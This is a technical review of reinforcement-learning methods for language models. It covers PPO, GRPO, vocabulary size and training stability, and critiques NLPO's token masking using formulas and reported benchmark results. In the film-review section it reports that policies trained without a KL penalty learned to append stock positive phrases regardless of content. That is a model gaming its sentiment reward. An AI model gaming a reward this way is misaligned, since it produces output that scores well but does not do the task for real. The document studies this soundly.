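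Marek and Ryabinin note that FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. Programmers can come closer to eliminating it by making both programs perform their additions in the same order, but this takes extra engineering and uses the hardware less efficiently. For mixture-of-experts models, they can record which subnetworks the sampler used and reuse them in training. DPPO without this measure did better than GRPO and CISPO with it, and adding it improved DPPO further. None of these fixes removes the mismatch caused by outdated weights. Another proposal keeps the sampler from choosing the least likely tokens, where the two programs' ratios differ most.

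### How far the results apply to PPO with a value network

Almost all of this evidence comes from methods without a value network. Qi and colleagues define PPO by its clipped loss and so count GRPO as a form of PPO, but their experiments compute advantages from group averages. Zhang, Kim and colleagues; Zhang, Lu and colleagues; and Huang, Zhang and colleagues also used no value network, and neither did Marek and Ryabinin when they tested PPO's clip.

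The formula for the probability ratio doesn't depend on where the advantages come from. VAPO, which has a value network, provides direct evidence that the usual upper clipping limit can be too tight for reasoning tasks. But changing the clipping range made little difference in Zheng and colleagues' preference training with PPO.

The finding about harmful negative updates may transfer less well to PPO. GRPO gives every token in a failed response the same negative advantage, including tokens in correct steps to which the model rightly assigned high probability. An accurate value network would give those steps advantages near zero and give a negative advantage to the step where the solution went wrong. Marek and Ryabinin point out that it would also cancel drift on average, because the average advantage at every partial response would be zero. The value networks that Li and colleagues measured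 were far less accurate than this. When the value predictions are nearly flat and $\lambda = 1$, PPO penalizes the tokens in a failed response almost as uniformly as GRPO does, so it probably has much of the same problem.

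## Is the size of the vocabulary what makes training unstable?

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that the size of the action space, which for a language model is its vocabulary, is "a core cause of instability". GPT-2 and GPT-3 choose each token from about 50,000, and Google's T5 from about 32,000. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms for discrete actions were developed on problems such as video games, where a player has only a handful of moves. The team designed NLPO, which masks unlikely tokens during training to shrink the action space.

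In supervised training, each example shows the correct token, so a single update can raise that token's probability and lower all the others. In reinforcement learning, the policy gets feedback on a token only by sampling it, and more tokens take longer to try. This is a reason to expect a larger vocabulary to slow learning, but not to make it unstable. The most direct evidence on vocabulary size comes from machine translation, where researchers measured how much models improved but not how often runs collapsed.

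### Correct tokens that the policy rarely tries

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities from a trained translation model. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens with the highest starting probabilities earned 1, and all others earned 0. REINFORCE then updated the scores that determine these probabilities up to a million times. Learning was much easier here than in real training because every token had its own noise-free reward and the learning rate was about a thousand times the usual one.

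The correct token became the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real translation model, when the top choice was wrong, the correct token was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

The formula for the average update explains this. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, $\pi_i$ its probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward under the current policy, REINFORCE changes $z_i$ on average in proportion to

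$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Suppose the average reward is 0.9, the favourite token has probability 0.6 and reward 1, and the correct token has probability 0.01 and reward 2. The favourite gets a push of $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ and the correct token only $0.01 \times 1.1 = 0.011$. At first the favourite gains more than five times as fast, although its reward is half as large. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports the same problem with REINFORCE in newer models, and attributes missed solutions partly to weak updates on unlikely tokens.

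The size of the vocabulary doesn't appear in the formula. A model with 1,000 tokens that gave the correct token a probability of 0.01 would learn it just as slowly, if the average reward were the same. Masking wouldn't help either, because if a mask excludes the correct token, the policy never samples it and so never learns that it earns a reward.

Choshen and colleagues also trained a full German–English translation system. They scored it with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they replaced the reward with a constant 1 for every translation, the score still rose to 30.72. In both cases the model had come to give more probability to its most likely tokens, and they suspected that this change, rather than the reward, had produced the gain. They listed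 the large action space among several likely obstacles, along with rare rewards and a starting model that already gives very high probability to its top tokens.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, showed that this result depends on how much the model has left to learn. When they trained a German–English model further on the same data, they too got small gains, from 34.12 to at most 34.68. They then used rewards to adapt a model trained on one collection of texts, WMT15, to another, IWSLT14.

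| Training after WMT15 | BLEU on IWSLT14 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient with a constant reward | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient with BLEU as the reward | 22.62 |
| The same, minus the average past reward | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on IWSLT14 | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training samples several translations of each sentence (five here) and shifts probability from the worse ones to the better ones. The reward clearly mattered in this case. With the vocabulary unchanged, subtracting an average reward as a baseline nearly doubled the gain from policy gradient, and comparing several samples, as minimum risk training does, tripled it. A baseline and a higher sampling temperature also moved more correct tokens up from the lowest ranks. Much of what looked like a limit of large action spaces therefore came from noisy updates and from tests that left little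 room for improvement.

### Training with 1,000 tokens instead of 30,000

A year later, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the vocabulary size directly. They trained models to translate German, Czech, Russian and Turkish into English, on 208,000 to 284,000 sentence pairs per language. One version had an output vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens, and the other had only 1,000, so it had to build most words from shorter pieces. They gave both versions supervised training, then minimum risk training with BLEU as the reward, mixed with some of the supervised loss.

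| Source language | Large vocabulary, before and after | Gain | Small vocabulary, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25.07 → 25.67 | 0.60 | 21.83 → 23.23 | 1.40 |
| Czech | 15.16 → 15.33 | 0.17 | 13.79 → 14.62 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 16.67 → 16.90 | 0.23 | 14.63 → 15.73 | 1.10 |
| Turkish | 12.76 → 12.98 | 0.22 | 10.37 → 11.96 | 1.59 |

On average, reinforcement learning added 1.23 points with the small vocabulary and 0.31 with the large one. In preliminary tests, changing the random seed moved scores by only about 0.01, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. The small-vocabulary models also got better at moving correct tokens up from low ranks, which Choshen and colleagues had found difficult.

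This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it has a serious confounder. Cutting the vocabulary made the models worse before reinforcement learning began, by 1.4 to 3.2 points, so they had more to regain. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had already found that rewards help most where a model has most to learn. Czech, where cutting the vocabulary had lowered scores the least, also gained the least from reinforcement learning. Even after their larger gains, the small-vocabulary models scored below the large-vocabulary models that had received no reinforcement learning. The large-vocabulary model also began reinforcement learning with slightly more concentrated probabilities, by the researchers' measure, which would slow its learning whatever the size of its vocabulary.

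Yehudai and colleagues then tried to make a large vocabulary behave like a small one. The last layer of a language model holds a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. If two tokens have similar embeddings, an update that favours one also tends to favour the other, so the policy needn't learn about each separately. In a toy problem, the researchers copied each of ten actions 400 times to make 4,000. Learning was much faster when all copies of an action started with the same embedding, and faster still when training left the embeddings fixed. Every version had 4,000 actions, so the difficulty depended on how many the policy had to treat as different.

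The translation experiments used frozen embeddings from BERT, a model trained on far more text. The final models scored 1.5 points higher on average than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the same 30,526-token vocabulary. But most of that difference existed before reinforcement learning started, because the BERT embeddings had already raised the supervised models' average from 17.0 to 18.1. Reinforcement learning added about 0.65 points with the frozen BERT embeddings and 0.22 without them, so the embeddings did improve its results, but by much less than 1.5 points.

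### How many tokens the policy really chooses from

A fine-tuned language model concentrates most of its probability on a small part of its vocabulary. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) measured this in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, fine-tuned on helpful and harmless dialogue, before any reinforcement learning. After the first token of a response, the most likely token held about 60% of the probability at each step, and the 16 most likely held over 90%. The next 48 added little. The first token was much less certain because only the prompt constrained it.

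Ahmadian and colleagues argue that earlier reports of trouble with large action spaces involved models that started from random or weak weights. That distinction makes sense because, unlike a fine-tuned model, a policy that gives 32,000 tokens equal probability tries any particular one only about once in 32,000 attempts, so its learning time depends on the size of its vocabulary. Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that their methods would fail from a random start, because no sampled translation would earn a reward.

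The researchers supported their argument by varying $\lambda$ in PPO. If gradients were dangerously noisy, $\lambda = 1$ should have done worst, since it reduces noise the least. Instead it gave the highest reward, and the reward fell as $\lambda$ dropped to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Switching off clipping also did no harm, though clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss. The test doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because $\lambda = 1$ also relies least on the value network's forecasts, and it covers only fairly short responses to preference prompts. In Yuan and colleagues' long mathematical responses, $\lambda = 1$ for the policy did clearly worse than 0.95, so noise can still be a problem there.

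Individual positions also differ from this average. A token inside a common phrase may have a probability near 1, while the start of a new sentence has many reasonable continuations. The 10% outside the top 16 still matters, because the policy would pick about ten tokens from it in a 100-token response, most of them probably ordinary words.

### Why concentration matters more than vocabulary size

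We can calculate how much noise one choice of token adds to the gradient. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the starting point, the gradient of a token's probability with respect to the raw scores. Dividing by the probability gives the gradient of its logarithm. If the policy samples token $a$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_a}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}[j = a] - \pi_j,$$

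where $\mathbf{1}[j=a]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other. Squaring these numbers and adding them up over the vocabulary gives

$$(1-\pi_a)^2 + \sum_{j \ne a}\pi_j^2 \;=\; 1 - 2\pi_a + \sum_j \pi_j^2.$$

The policy samples token $a$ with probability $\pi_a$, so the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_z \log \pi_a\|^2\big] = 1 - 2\sum_j \pi_j^2 + \sum_j \pi_j^2 = 1 - \sum_j \pi_j^2.$$

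The gradient averages zero, so this number is also its total variance. If the advantage has a fixed size, the variance of the update is this number times the squared advantage.

The result can never exceed 1, however many tokens there are.

| Probabilities | Vocabulary | Average squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2 | 0.5 |
| All equal | 10 | 0.9 |
| All equal | 50,257 | 0.99998 |
| Top token 0.9, the other token 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
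| Top token 0.9, the rest shared equally | 50,257 | 0.19 |

Increasing the vocabulary from ten tokens to 50,257 raises the noise by only 11% if all tokens are equally likely. If the top token has a probability of 0.9, increasing the vocabulary from two tokens to 50,257 raises the noise by less than 6%. But giving one token a probability of 0.9, rather than making all tokens equally likely, cuts the noise to about a fifth. How concentrated the probabilities are therefore matters far more than the number of tokens, at least for the size of the gradient at the raw scores.

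Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, extended this reasoning to the inside of the network. They proved that, provided no layer stretches or shrinks signals without limit, the norm of a sampled token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. The vocabulary size $N$ enters only the lower bound, through the factor $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$, which is 1.41 for two tokens and practically 1 for 32,000.

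So a token with probability 0.05 produces a gradient up to about 19 times as large as one with probability 0.95. This is consistent with the finding that REINFORCE hardly moves unlikely tokens. An unlikely token causes a large update when the policy samples it, but this happens so rarely that the token's average effect on its own probability is small. These rare, large updates can still add considerable noise.

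Yang and colleagues observed this noise in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning logic puzzles with GRPO. When they updated the model only on sampled tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of likely tokens changed more than when they updated on the likely tokens themselves. In a normal update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 became more likely. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. The gradient from tokens with probabilities below 0.2 had about four times the norm of the full gradient, while the gradient from tokens above 0.8 had half the full norm.

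These results show that unlikely tokens can disturb training, but the tokens counted as unlikely here are mostly not the least likely in the vocabulary. A token with a probability of 0.2 is often the policy's second choice, and a mask that removes only very rare tokens keeps it. Yang and colleagues' two remedies also keep all tokens. One gives less weight to updates on less likely tokens, and the other updates on unlikely tokens before likely ones. Used together on a three-billion-parameter model, they improved the puzzle score by 46.2% in relative terms.

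The formula also shows that masking very rare tokens removes little noise. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.9 and the masked tokens have a combined probability of 0.0001. Each masked token has a squared gradient of about $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$, so together they contribute about $0.0001 \times 1.81 \approx 0.00018$ to the average squared gradient of 0.19, or roughly 0.1% of the noise. If such a mask prevents collapse, it must do so other than by lowering the average noise.

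### When the unlikely tokens come back

One possibility is that a single bad token ruins the rest of a response. For that kind of damage, the average per token isn't the right measure. What counts is the chance that a response contains at least one such token. If the excluded tokens have a total probability of $\varepsilon$ at every step, that chance over $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

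With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the chance that a response contains at least one is 0.5% for 48 tokens, about the length of a short summary, and 81% for 16,384 tokens of reasoning.

| Excluded probability per step | 48 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.05% | 1% | 15% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 10% | 81% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 63% | nearly 100% |

The share of sampled tokens that come from the tail is the same in every column. But in a batch of 512 short summaries, only two or three responses would contain a token from the 0.0001 tail, while about 412 would in a batch of 512 long responses. If such a token usually led to a wrong answer, many responses that might have been correct would fail. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and a nearly flat value network would then make thousands of sensible tokens less likely because of one token from the tail.

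How serious this is depends on what the model generates after the bad token. The model may recover from a misplaced word, in which case 81% is the chance of a harmless slip. The calculation also assumes that the tail has the same probability at every step, but in practice it's larger where the policy is uncertain. Response length affects the result far more than vocabulary size does. Cutting the vocabulary from 50,000 tokens to 1,000 doesn't help if the unsuitable tokens that remain still have a combined probability of 0.0001.

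Vocabulary size could still affect stability indirectly, because a larger vocabulary has more tokens that almost never fit, and a model may give each of them a little probability. If each of 50,000 bad tokens had a probability of one in a billion, their total would be only 0.00005. Reaching 0.0001 would take an average of two in a billion. None of the translation studies shows whether real models give bad tokens that much probability.

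### Too many decisions instead of too many choices

Long responses also involve more decisions, which might be the real cause of the instability. If every token has the same advantage and an average squared gradient of 0.19, the noise from separate tokens adds up to about 9 over 48 tokens and about 3,100 over 16,384. Many implementations divide by the number of tokens, which reduces the size of the update but doesn't solve the credit assignment problem.

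*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to reduce the number of decisions without changing the vocabulary. The policy still writes one token at a time, but the training software groups neighbouring tokens into "macro actions", usually of a fixed length. The probability of a macro action is the product of its tokens' probabilities. PPO computes one importance ratio, one value and one advantage for each macro action.

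Treating groups of tokens as single actions helped on all three preference tasks tested with Google's Gemma models, even though it greatly increases the number of possible actions. With a 50,257-token vocabulary, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible groups of five tokens. If the number of possible actions made PPO unstable, grouping should make training much worse. The figures are reward-model scores, so they can be compared only within a task.

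| Task | PPO, 2 billion parameters | Grouped | PPO, 7 billion parameters | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.84 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Answers to questions (WebGPT) | −0.62 | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.56 |

With the grouped method, the smaller model needed about 1,700 updates on summaries to reach the score PPO reached after 3,700. Human raters preferred the grouped method's summaries in 74% of comparisons for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one. In dialogue they preferred it in only 52% and 56% of comparisons, and with 50 examples that is hardly distinguishable from a tie. On programming problems, where the reward came from running the code, the larger model's first-attempt success rate rose from 6.98% to 9.48%.

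Chai and colleagues also varied the length of the groups. Groups of 3, 5 and 10 tokens all earned more reward than single tokens, and so did treating the whole response as one action. For summaries, treating the whole response as one action earned the highest reward, but groups of 5 gave a better balance of qualities in GPT-4's evaluation. These experiments measured speed and final quality rather than how often runs collapse.

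They explain the improvement by saying that fewer actions lie between a decision and its reward, which lowers the variance of the gradient. That can't be the whole explanation. Log-probabilities add up, so for a plain policy gradient with a single reward $R$ at the end,

$$R\sum_{\text{groups}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{group}) \;=\; R\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

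Grouping tokens changes nothing here, so it doesn't change the variance either. It must help through the parts of PPO that work step by step, such as the value network, the advantage estimate and clipping.

The advantage estimate is a likely candidate. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of about 8% in the advantage of the first token of a 50-token summary. Grouping the tokens in fives reduces the summary to ten steps and raises the weight to 63%. The value network also learns from ten predictions instead of 50. Similar changes helped PPO on long reasoning, where researchers kept the reward's weight from shrinking with distance and trained the value network at fewer positions.

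Ahmadian and colleagues' results fit this reading. They compared a policy gradient that treats every token as an action, with $\lambda = 1$ so that the reward didn't fade, with one that treats the whole response as a single action. The single-action version's win rates were only 0.3 to 3 points higher. Once the reward reaches every token at full strength, the number of actions seems to matter much less, at least for responses as short as theirs.

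## How does NLPO restrict the choice of tokens, and did it beat PPO?

Grouping tokens improved PPO while leaving the whole vocabulary available. With masking, the policy still chooses one token at a time, but the software first removes most of the vocabulary. This changes a fine-tuned model's behavior relatively little, because the model rarely chooses the removed tokens anyway, but it almost completely changes the behavior of a policy that starts from random weights.

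### Masking with a fixed language model

Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, used a mask to train a policy from random weights, a method they call TrufLL. The policy receives a picture and an answer, such as a photo of a cat and the word "black", and has to write a question that fits both. A second model, already trained to answer questions about pictures, answers the policy's question. The policy receives a reward if the two answers match.

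A separate language model, which stays fixed, supplies the mask. At each step it reads the words so far, without seeing the picture, and gives every word a probability. In the main experiments, the software keeps the set $V^-$ of words whose probability is above a threshold and applies a masked softmax,

$$\pi^-_\theta(w \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v \in V^-} e^{z_v}} \quad \text{for } w \in V^-,$$

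where $z_w$ is the policy's own raw score for word $w$. All other words get probability zero. The mask removes words that would be ungrammatical, and the policy learns from the rewards which of the remaining words suit the picture.

The table shows how often the answering model's first answer was correct. CLEVR uses simple artificial scenes, and VQAv2 uses real photographs.

| Training | CLEVR, 86 words | VQAv2, 14,810 words |
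|---|---|---|
| PPO from random weights | 17% | 1% |
| The same, with a KL penalty towards a model of the task's questions | 14% | 11% |
| The same, with a KL penalty towards a more general model | 17% | 1% |
| TrufLL, mask from the model of the task's questions | 56% | 35% |
| TrufLL, mask from the more general model | 48% | 34% |
| Supervised training | 30% | 38% |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 44% | 41% |

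The mask turned an almost complete failure on VQAv2 into a result close to supervised training. A KL penalty towards the same language models gives the policy the same information about grammar, but it helped far less. Vocabulary size can't have been the whole problem, because unmasked PPO also did badly with an 86-word vocabulary. The mask probably helped mainly by excluding words that can't follow the preceding ones.

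It also made the questions less varied on CLEVR. When the policy wrote ten questions for the same picture and answer, they overlapped by 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. After supervised training and PPO, the overlap was 0.46.

TrufLL needs the mask after training too, because the policy has only learned to choose among permitted words. Martin and colleagues tried to train a policy that didn't need it. They still sampled with the mask but changed the importance ratio so that the update applied to the unmasked policy. This worked fairly well on CLEVR, where the score without a mask was 50% and the policy gave 96% of its probability to words the mask would have permitted. On VQAv2, the score fell from 35% to 7%, and permitted words had only 8% of the probability.

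PPO's clip may explain the difference. Let $K$ be the total probability of the permitted words under the unmasked policy. Masking divides each of their probabilities by $K$, so the ratio of unmasked to masked probability starts at $K$ instead of 1. The VQAv2 mask kept words with a probability above 0.005, so it kept fewer than 200. An untrained policy that spreads its probability evenly over 14,810 words gives 200 of them a total of about 1.4%. With a ratio of 0.014, PPO shrinks the gradient for a good word to 1.4% of its normal size and removes the gradient for a bad word, because the ratio is already below 0.8. On CLEVR the threshold was 0.05, which permits fewer than 20 of the 86 words, so $K$ could be as high as 0.22.

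### Masking with a copy of the policy

NLPO takes its mask from the policy itself because Ramamurthy and colleagues wanted the mask to reflect what the policy had learned about the task, which a mask from a fixed model can't do. They released the method in RL4LMs, an open-source library that also contains PPO and two older algorithms, TRPO and A2C.

NLPO starts training with two identical copies of the language model, the policy (or learner) and the masking policy. Before the learner generates each token, the masking policy computes its own probabilities for the next token, given the same text. NLPO sorts the tokens from most to least likely under the masking policy and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than $p$, usually 0.9. It then sets the learner's probabilities for all other tokens to zero, rescales its probabilities for the kept tokens and samples one of them.

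The remaining steps are the same as in PPO, except that NLPO copies the current policy's weights into the masking policy every $\mu$ iterations. The masking policy needs extra memory and computation because it is as large as the current policy and has to process every response.

If $V_\psi^p(s)$ is the set of tokens that the masking policy keeps after text $s$, the learner samples from

$$\pi^{\text{mask}}_\theta(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,/\,K_\theta(s) & \text{if } a \in V_\psi^p(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad K_\theta(s) = \sum_{b \in V_\psi^p(s)} \pi_\theta(b \mid s).$$

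$K_\theta(s)$, the kept mass, is the total probability that the learner gives to the permitted tokens. The published formula uses the same policy to choose those tokens and to supply the probabilities, so it is exact only immediately after the weights are copied.

A vocabulary of five tokens shows what happens between copies:

| Token | Masking policy | Learner, some iterations later | Learner after masking |
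|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.533 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.200 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |

With $p = 0.9$, the masking policy keeps A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.92. The learner gives these three tokens a total of 0.75, so the software divides their probabilities by 0.75. Token D has a probability of 0.20 under the learner, but the learner can't choose it because the mask is out of date. Once the software copies the weights again, the mask keeps all four tokens, because A, B and D add up to only 0.80 and adding C brings the total above 0.9.

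An excluded token can therefore return if its probability rises. The learner never samples it while it is excluded, so the rise has to come from updates for other tokens, which share the same weights, and not from rewards for choosing it.

### Which probabilities belong in the importance ratio?

The published pseudocode samples responses with the mask but computes the importance ratio without it, as

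$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The denominator should be the probability with which the software actually sampled the token. For a permitted token, that is $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s)/K_{\text{old}}$, where $K_{\text{old}}$ is the kept mass at the time of sampling. The right numerator depends on how people will use the model. If they will keep the mask, it should be the new masked probability, and the ratio becomes

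$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/K_\theta}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s)/K_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s)} \times \frac{K_{\text{old}}}{K_\theta}.$$

If they will drop the mask, the numerator is the plain new probability, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s)} \times K_{\text{old}},$$

which is the version Martin and colleagues used when they removed TrufLL's mask.

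If an update raises the probabilities of A, B and C in the example by a fifth each, to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.18, the total probability of the kept tokens rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

| Ratio for any permitted token | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 | 1.20 |
| For a model used with the mask | 1 | 1.00 |
| For a model used without the mask | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The published ratio has reached the clipping limit, so PPO would stop raising the probabilities of these three tokens, even though the increase so far hasn't affected the samples. With the mask on, the learner still samples each token with the same probability as before, because the three have kept their proportions.

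The published ratio also alters the direction of the update. For a permitted token, $\log \pi_\theta = \log \pi^{\text{mask}}_\theta + \log K_\theta$. At the first gradient step after sampling, the average update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi^{\text{mask}}_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log K_\theta,$$

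where the averages are over masked samples. The last term vanishes if the advantages average zero, as they would with a perfect value network. If the value network is too optimistic, the average advantage is negative, and the term moves probability away from the permitted tokens and towards tokens that the learner hasn't tried. Token D could have grown this way. With an average advantage of −0.1, its raw score receives a push of $0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.02$ without a single sample. Rescaling the advantages to average zero over a batch doesn't prevent this, because they can still average above or below zero after any particular piece of text.

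With a fresh copy and $p = 0.9$, the kept mass is between 0.9 and 1. If the kept mass stays in that range, the factor $K_{\text{old}}/K_\theta$ lies between 0.9 and 1.11, a range about half as wide as PPO's clipping range. The error is modest at NLPO's usual setting but grows when $p$ is smaller or the copy is older.

The published descriptions also differ on which policy generates the responses. In the pseudocode it is the masking policy, which would make the data as old as the copy, but in the text it is the learner, restricted by the masking policy. The Allen Institute for AI's *Natural Language Policy Optimization*, a short web page about the method, also says the learner generates them. If the masking policy generated them, the ratio's denominator would have to be that policy's probability after masking, which for token A is $0.50/0.92 = 0.54$.

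The best account of what the RL4LMs code did is *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, by Qian, Xu and Dupenloup, who worked with it. They found two forms of masking in the library. One takes the mask from the current policy, and the other from a copy refreshed at intervals. They report that both forms train an unmasked policy. That agrees with the numerator in the pseudocode but doesn't settle which probability the code stored for the denominator.

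An experiment with $p = 0.1$ gives indirect evidence that the code used unmasked probabilities. At that setting, the mask keeps a single token wherever the most likely one has a probability above 0.1. That token's masked probability is 1 before and after any update, so a fully masked ratio would have no gradient there. The policy still learned to write more positive text. This isn't proof, because the mask keeps more than one token where the policy is very uncertain, and a fully masked ratio could have a gradient in those places.

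The pseudocode may also contain a mistake, as the paper's formula for the KL penalty does. That formula has its two log-probabilities swapped, so it would reward a policy for drifting away from the starting model. In the experiments, the penalty limited this drift, so the code can't have followed the formula as printed.

### Film reviews: a small difference between the methods

To compare NLPO with PPO, Ramamurthy and colleagues built GRUE, a benchmark of seven writing tasks: continuing film reviews, writing sentences from given words, summarising news, describing tables, translating English into German, answering questions about stories and holding everyday conversations. They used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters for the film reviews and T5-base with 220 million for the other tasks.

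In the film-review task, the model reads up to 64 tokens of a review and adds 48 more. The reward comes from a classifier that estimates how positive the text is. The researchers measured fluency as perplexity under GPT-2, where lower means more natural text. Before training, the model scored 0.489 for sentiment, with a perplexity of 32.2. Supervised training on positive reviews raised sentiment to 0.539 and perplexity to 35.5.

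They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the trained model at a target distance from the starting model. Each result below is the average over five random seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Target KL | PPO sentiment | NLPO sentiment | PPO perplexity | NLPO perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.546 ± 0.022 | 0.564 ± 0.043 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 ± 0.022 | 0.582 ± 0.037 | 33.8 | 33.5 |
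| 0.1 | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 0.611 ± 0.023 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| No penalty | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 0.858 ± 0.029 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| 0.1, after supervised training | 0.626 ± 0.014 | 0.620 ± 0.014 | 35.0 | 34.8 |
| No penalty, after supervised training | 0.796 ± 0.004 | 0.777 ± 0.042 | 42.9 | 41.0 |

NLPO has the higher sentiment score in three rows and PPO in the other three. At a target of 0.1, NLPO leads by 0.009, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.012, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

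Ramamurthy and colleagues also describe NLPO as more stable than PPO. But when training started from the original model and used a KL penalty, NLPO's sentiment scores varied more between seeds than PPO's at every KL target. Five seeds are too few to show that NLPO is less stable, but these runs don't support the claim that it is more stable.

Without the KL penalty, both methods learned to add stock phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about, and the number of different word pairs in their output fell by about a third. The mask didn't prevent this because it is based on a periodically updated copy of the policy. Once the policy gives a stock phrase high probability, the next copy does too, and the phrase stays among the permitted tokens. Like PPO's clip, the mask doesn't compare the policy with a fixed model, so keeping the text natural depended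 on the KL penalty.

### The settings in which NLPO led

NLPO did better in a different set of film-review runs, which varied the discount on later rewards. With a discount of 0.95, NLPO had a sentiment score of 0.637 ± 0.013 and a perplexity of 32.7, while PPO had 0.605 ± 0.023 and 33.5. The sentiment gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which would normally be fairly convincing.

The same NLPO result also appears as the best in a test of NLPO's own settings. That test varied $p$ with a copy every 20 iterations, and varied the interval between copies with the same best result in common:

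| NLPO setting | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.1$ | 0.579 ± 0.021 | 32.5 |
| $p = 0.3$ | 0.588 ± 0.019 | 32.5 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 0.588 ± 0.010 | 32.4 |
| $p = 0.7$ | 0.619 ± 0.013 | 32.4 |
| $p = 0.9$, copy every 20 iterations | 0.637 ± 0.013 | 32.7 |
| Copy every iteration | 0.594 ± 0.018 | 32.7 |
| Copy every 10 iterations | 0.622 ± 0.014 | 32.7 |
| Copy every 50 iterations | 0.603 ± 0.015 | 33.4 |

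The comparison therefore compares the best of eight NLPO configurations with one PPO result. The average over all eight is 0.604, almost the same as PPO's 0.605. That average is a little unfair to NLPO, since nobody would choose $p = 0.1$ in practice. The other settings came from the best PPO model, so PPO had some tuning too. But NLPO had two additional settings to tune, and picking the best of several noisy results makes a method look better than it is. The standard settings listed for film reviews include an interval of 5 iterations instead of 20, which may be why NLPO scored only 0.611 in the earlier comparison.

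Sentiment generally rose as the mask let more tokens through, whereas the strictest mask should have helped most if a large action space were the main problem. With $p = 1$, the mask excludes nothing and NLPO becomes PPO, so the only evidence for masking is the drop in sentiment from 0.637 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.605 with PPO. Perplexity hardly changed with $p$.

Varying the interval between copies doesn't show a clear benefit from a mask that learns, either. A run had 64,000 steps and updated the policy every 1,280, or 50 iterations in total. If NLPO counts iterations the same way, then with copying every 50 iterations, the mask comes from the original model for the whole run. This scored 0.603, slightly better than the 0.594 from copying at every iteration. Intervals in between scored best, as Ramamurthy and colleagues expected, but with five seeds the pattern is only suggestive.

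NLPO's advantage also depended on the discount:

| Discount | PPO sentiment | NLPO sentiment | PPO perplexity | NLPO perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.490 | 35.9 | 37.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.605 | 0.637 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| 1 (no discount) | 0.651 | 0.624 | 41.0 | 43.7 |

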